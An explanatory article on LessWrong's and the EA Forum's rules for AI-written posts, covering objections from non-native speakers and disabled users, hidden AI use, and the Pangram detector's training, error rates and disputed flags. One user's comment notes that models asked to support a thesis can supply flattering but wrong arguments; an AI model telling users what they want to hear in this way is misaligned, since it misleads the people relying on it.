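The critic's essay supported banning AI-written comments and quick takes, as well as AI posts with minimal human input. The critic later added that LessWrong could keep the current rule for users below some level of karma, and compared restricting everyone to banning cars because some people drive drunk. Herd agreed in principle, but said there was no equivalent of a breathalyser to measure how much human thought had gone into a piece of writing.

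### Language and disability

The rule can put a heavier burden on people who find it hard to write in English. The critic argued that LLMs translate better than older tools, so the moderators must either make an exception for non-native speakers, which would concede that the rule is arbitrary, or make it harder for these people to take part.

An exception for translation could depend on what the model did instead of who the author was, so it would not have to be arbitrary. One user would happily have banned AI writing altogether, but thought there might be exceptions for transcription and machine translation. LessWrong's definitions do not mention translation. Translation is compatible with the testimony argument in principle, because the claims start with the author, but a writer with limited English is less likely to notice when a model has changed "may" to "will".

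Disability raises a similar problem. The user who compared two comments under LessWrong's 2025 policy, one written with Claude and one without, said that their brain was "kind of weird" and that Claude put their thoughts into normal language. They estimated that Claude accounted for 40 to 50% of their thinking. James Miller, who relied on AI after a stroke, believed that people also judge ideas better with AI than alone, and that this was certainly true for people with some brain damage. Another user agreed, provided the person used AI skilfully, but warned that starting with a thesis and asking a model for supporting arguments can produce flattering points that sound good but are wrong.

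The moderators had refused exceptions of this kind under the 2025 policy. Under the current policy, they answered Miller by offering a content block, which lets such authors publish but labels their text. Some readers take the label as a reason to skip the text, so the block does not fully meet the objection.

### Honest users and hidden use

The critic also argued that the policy rewards people who break it, because careful users will give up AI or label it, while others will hide it, write faster and make up a growing share of the forum. Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that many LessWrong posts already had undisclosed AI help, and thought it silly for authors to spend time removing the signs. On the EA Forum, some people made needless disclosures and others made misleading ones, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

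A moderator told another critic that LessWrong does not depend on the honour system, because it checks posts with automated tools and human review. This answers the objection only as far as those checks catch people who try to hide their AI use. One user proposed reversing the labels, so that authors would mark the sections they had written themselves. That would feel less like a punishment, but a dishonest author could just as easily mark AI text as their own. A user who didn't mind disclosing AI help said that labelling made them think more clearly, because they had to work out how much of a sentence was theirs and how much was Claude's.

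### AI-assisted research

Shortly before the March 2026 policy took effect, a user argued that labels would discourage people from using AI for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Researchers who used AI would have to produce good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label. The user thought good work should be enough, and did not see why anyone would spend weeks or months guiding an AI through a project if readers would treat the result like careless chatbot output.

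The moderator who replied said that the policy does not restrict research. AI had probably done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which was fine, and only text that the AI wrote would need a label. The moderator also thought that current models could not do useful alignment research on their own, or at least not so easily that having an expert check the result and write it up would be a burden. If that changed, it would probably happen inside AI companies first, and the forum would have to rethink much more than its labeling rules.

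This is a good answer for a single project, because writing a report takes little time compared with months of research. It is weaker if one person can supervise dozens of projects, since writing then becomes the slowest part. It also depends on a judgement about models from early 2026.

The user suggested ways for trusted people to avoid the stigma, such as giving up some karma or having a credit account that would run down if they repeatedly posted bad AI work. The user also advised the moderators to treat the new rule as temporary. Habryka had similarly predicted in the NATO thread that within a year or two LessWrong would have to make another big change to how it handled AI writing.

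## How AI text is detected and rejected

The labelling rule works only if LessWrong can detect AI text that authors leave unlabelled. The site relies first on Pangram, the commercial detector, and then on its moderators, who read newcomers' posts and decide doubtful cases.

### From submission to rejection

Software scores each new post for signs of AI writing, ignoring anything inside a content block. If the score is above a threshold, the site rejects the post automatically. A post that passes goes live if its author is an approved user. A newcomer's post goes first to a moderator, who can still reject it as AI-written or poor.

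Until March 2026, automatic rejection applied only to new users. The team then extended it to approved users to end the previous year's uneven enforcement. LessWrong also lowered the threshold because of what moderators had seen coming through over a few months, but its announcement doesn't include the old or new figure. A lower threshold catches more AI text, but it also risks rejecting more posts that people wrote with some help from a model.

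Rejected authors get a standard message with stock reasons, one of which is headed "Not obviously not Language Model". Moderators can reject a newcomer's submission if they doubt that a human wrote it, without having to show that the author used AI. The message explains that LLM writing is generally not good enough for the site, and that the team particularly doesn't want it from people with no record of good contributions. It suggests that authors who want to try again write something short that concentrates on their strongest argument.

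Authors who didn't use an LLM can appeal through Intercom, the site's chat service, but they have to convince a moderator that they are a real person. Moderators may still reject the post if it isn't good enough. Authors who did use AI can move the text into a content block, but James Miller found that this requires starting a new post.

Penalties increase for people who persist. When a user complained in 2025 that the first policy was unenforceable and carried no sanctions, a moderator answered that the team rejected suspected AI text, warned the people who posted it, and eventually deleted their work or banned them. The team was taking steps like these against several users a day. In another reply under the 2025 policy, someone argued that most contributors have interacted many times, so a person who lies to the moderators about using AI won't get away with it for long. That is more plausible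 for regulars than for someone who posts once and leaves.

### How much arrives

In spring 2025 LessWrong received four or five AI-written posts a day. By November 2025 a moderator reported a dozen a day and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours, which was not a complete list. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these posts, or 25 to 75 seconds per post at a dozen a day. Working out which ones contained a good idea would have taken hours.

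A critic of the policy later searched the public list of rejected posts for the label "LLM Writing" and found that moderators had applied it by hand about 12 times in six months. Nearly all the other uses were automatic. LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone, so the critic concluded that manual rejections for AI writing were equivalent to less than 1% of posts.

This is hard to reconcile with a moderator rejecting a dozen posts a day. The moderators may have been glancing over posts that the software had already rejected, or used another label, such as the one in the standard message. In either case, a small number of manual rejections could equally mean that little AI text arrives or that the detector catches most of it.

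The moderators don't know how much AI text they miss, because they get no complaints about text that readers also fail to recognise. In 2025 one moderator was quite confident of recognising LLM writing by eye, but said the team sometimes missed a post and then heard complaints from readers. A user asked how they could know that nobody had got AI text past both the moderators and the commenters.

### How Pangram works

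Pangram is itself a trained model. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, summarises how the company makes its training data:

1. It collects text that it knows people wrote.
2. An LLM reads each piece and writes a fresh one on the same topic.
3. An LLM also edits parts of the original human text.

The second step gives the detector human and AI texts on the same subject, so it has to learn from the writing rather than the topic. The third adds examples with wording from both a person and a model. The finished detector classifies segments of a document as human, AI or mixed.

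Pangram's maker claims that it wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, or about 1 piece in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI text, or about 1 in 300. In 2025, university researchers compared several detectors and found that Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on their test texts and did nearly as well on passages of under 50 words.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, but people easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged text is human. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (2026), by the organiser of a romance-book community with a problem of unlabelled AI novels, makes this mistake when it takes a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. That chance also depends on what share of the texts checked are AI-written. If 1% of a site's 100,000 posts were AI-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly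 flag about 10 posts and rightly flag nearly 1,000, so about 1 in 100 flagged posts would be human.

### Ruby's test

Some rejected users told the moderators that they had not used AI. Ruby searched LessWrong for human writing that the AI detector Pangram would flag, both to be fair to these users and to win a bounty that Pangram's Max Spero had advertised. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) describes the test, which Ruby ran in mid-November 2026 and published on 7 December, after an argument about Pangram broke out on Twitter.

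The main sample had 1,226 passages from before 2020, when no AI could have written them. They came from 982 posts and 150 comments by 658 authors, and were 100 to 1,000 words long. Ruby chose them because they seemed likely to set off the detector, but Pangram marked none of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. It also flagged none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, all but 20 of which were written before ChatGPT's release.

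Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 passages, but its error rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly flagged a share *p* of such passages, the chance of seeing no flags would be (1 − *p*)¹²²⁶. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24%, so higher rates are unlikely. The result fits the company's claim of 0.0041%, but would also fit a rate nearly 60 times as high. Ruby would have needed about 73,000 passages without a flag to support the company's figure at the same level of confidence.

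The calculation treats every passage as a separate trial. If false flags depend mostly on an author's style, further passages by the same person provide less evidence, so it is better to count authors. Zero false flags among 658 authors gives an upper limit of about 0.45%. But Ruby picked passages that looked risky, so the false-flag rate for ordinary posts of the period may be lower than for the sample.

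A bigger problem is that Pangram may have been trained on these passages, since the company trains it on human text and old LessWrong posts have been public for years. If so, it could be more accurate on them than on a new post by someone whose writing wasn't in the training data. Old text also can't show how accurate Pangram is for people whose style has changed since 2022. A critic of the March 2026 policy pointed out that AI writing has begun to influence human writing, and somebody who talks to Claude all day may pick up its habits. A sample of LessWrong's past authors is also a poor test of Pangram's accuracy for newcomers with limited English.

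Ruby also ran posts from different years through the detector, 80 by new users and 80 by established users for each year. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for samples of this size:

| Authors | Flagged in 2024 | Flagged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 16% (10–26%) | 74% (63–82%) |
| Established users | 3% (1–9%) | 6% (3–14%) |

The increase among new users is far too large to be chance. Wrongly flagged human text can't explain much of it either, unless Pangram makes that mistake hundreds of times more often on recent newcomers' writing than on the old passages. The increase among established users, from about two posts to about five, could easily be chance.

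A Pangram flag is stronger evidence against a new user than against an established one. Suppose the false positive rate really were 0.24%. Of 10,000 posts by established users, Pangram would flag about 600, and up to 24 of those (4%) would be human-written. Of 10,000 posts by new users, it would flag about 7,400. At most about 2,600 of the 10,000 would be human-written, so only about 6 of the flags (less than 0.1%) would be wrong. When LessWrong extended automatic rejection to approved users, it added the group in which a larger share of rejections could be mistaken.

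### Disputed results

The essayist Freddie deBoer describes an apparent false positive in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026). Someone accused him of using AI for a section of a roughly year-old post. Pangram rated the section, about 300 words long, 100% AI-written with high confidence, and deBoer got the same result when he tried it. He says that no LLM has written or edited anything he publishes. Pangram rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words long, 100% human.

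A single false flag would not be surprising. Even at the company's claimed rate, a million human texts would produce about 41 false flags, and people are much more likely to write about these than about correct results. The contradiction is more troubling because at least one of the two results must be wrong about those 300 words. It suggests that a result can depend on how much of a text someone submits. This could matter on LessWrong for a post that is mostly content blocks, since the detector would check only the short human parts.

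DeBoer's case is also hard to prove. Nobody doubts that a person wrote a post from 2015, but the only evidence that a person wrote a post from 2025 is usually the author's word. The same difficulty arose in September 2026, when Pangram rated a tweet by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as entirely AI-generated and Sacks replied that such detectors were bogus. A LessWrong moderator hearing an appeal also has to decide between a detector's rating and the author's word.

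In March 2026 a new member wrote a "letter to the editor" after reading the moderators' comments on rejected posts. The member supported a rule against AI text but objected to relying on detectors. QuillBot and GPTZero, two other detection tools, had rated three of the member's own papers 55%, 60% and 70% likely to contain AI writing. The member blamed a formal, structured style and a lifelong fondness for dashes, and feared that LessWrong would reject the careful writers it wanted. The member argued that this would reverse the usual legal principle by punishing the innocent so that no guilty person escaped.

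Ruby's test is fairly good evidence against this fear. Older LessWrong posts are full of long, structured arguments, and Pangram flagged none of the passages Ruby chose. The letter's evidence came from other detectors, as did the figure in another critic's essay. That essay cited a 2025 study in which GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. This figure is an average score, not the share of essays that GPTZero wrongly flagged.

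The letter's author would have been content for moderators to reject a post if it was 95% likely to be AI-written, or if a moderator thought it blatantly was. One user replied that nobody minded skilful use of AI and that the moderators only wanted to remove low-effort posts. Another thought the new policy was about to end that approach.

### Text with two authors

Ruby's old passages and the letter's papers contained no AI writing. Many disputes on LessWrong are about mixed text, where the correct result is much harder to define. The policy allows light editing by a model and requires a label for substantial editing, so a useful detector would have to tell the two apart.

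Pangram seems to classify some text differently from LessWrong's policy. Ronacher remarks that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant have probably seen Pangram call their posts 100% AI when it didn't feel that way to them. Those writers may underestimate how much the model changed, but some may have done only what LessWrong permits. Conversely, a moderator reported that Neel Nanda's four LLM-assisted posts each scored 0.0.

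The moderators' answers to Nanda suggested to one user that the real rule was whether a post seemed AI-written to a detector or to Oliver Habryka, and it bothered the user that the written policy did not say so. The complaint is reasonable because a detector can estimate whether wording resembles a model's but can't tell who wrote the first draft. Under the policy's definitions, who wrote the first draft can determine whether a post needs a label.

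### The EA Forum's labels

Since July 2026, the EA Forum has instead published AI-written posts and used Pangram to label them automatically as "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Posts with low scores get no label. The forum's moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide who needed to disclose AI use. They had found it "remarkably accurate", but did not say how many errors it made.

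The EA Forum chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabelled. LessWrong lowered its threshold, so fewer such posts go undetected there. EA Forum authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

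A mistaken label harms an author less than a mistaken rejection, since the post still appears, although some readers will skip it because of the label. On LessWrong, readers can't see a rejected post in the normal way, but authors can use content blocks to show exactly which paragraphs came from a model, which a single label for a whole post can't do.

The forum's moderators describe their approach as "liberal", a middle ground between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none.
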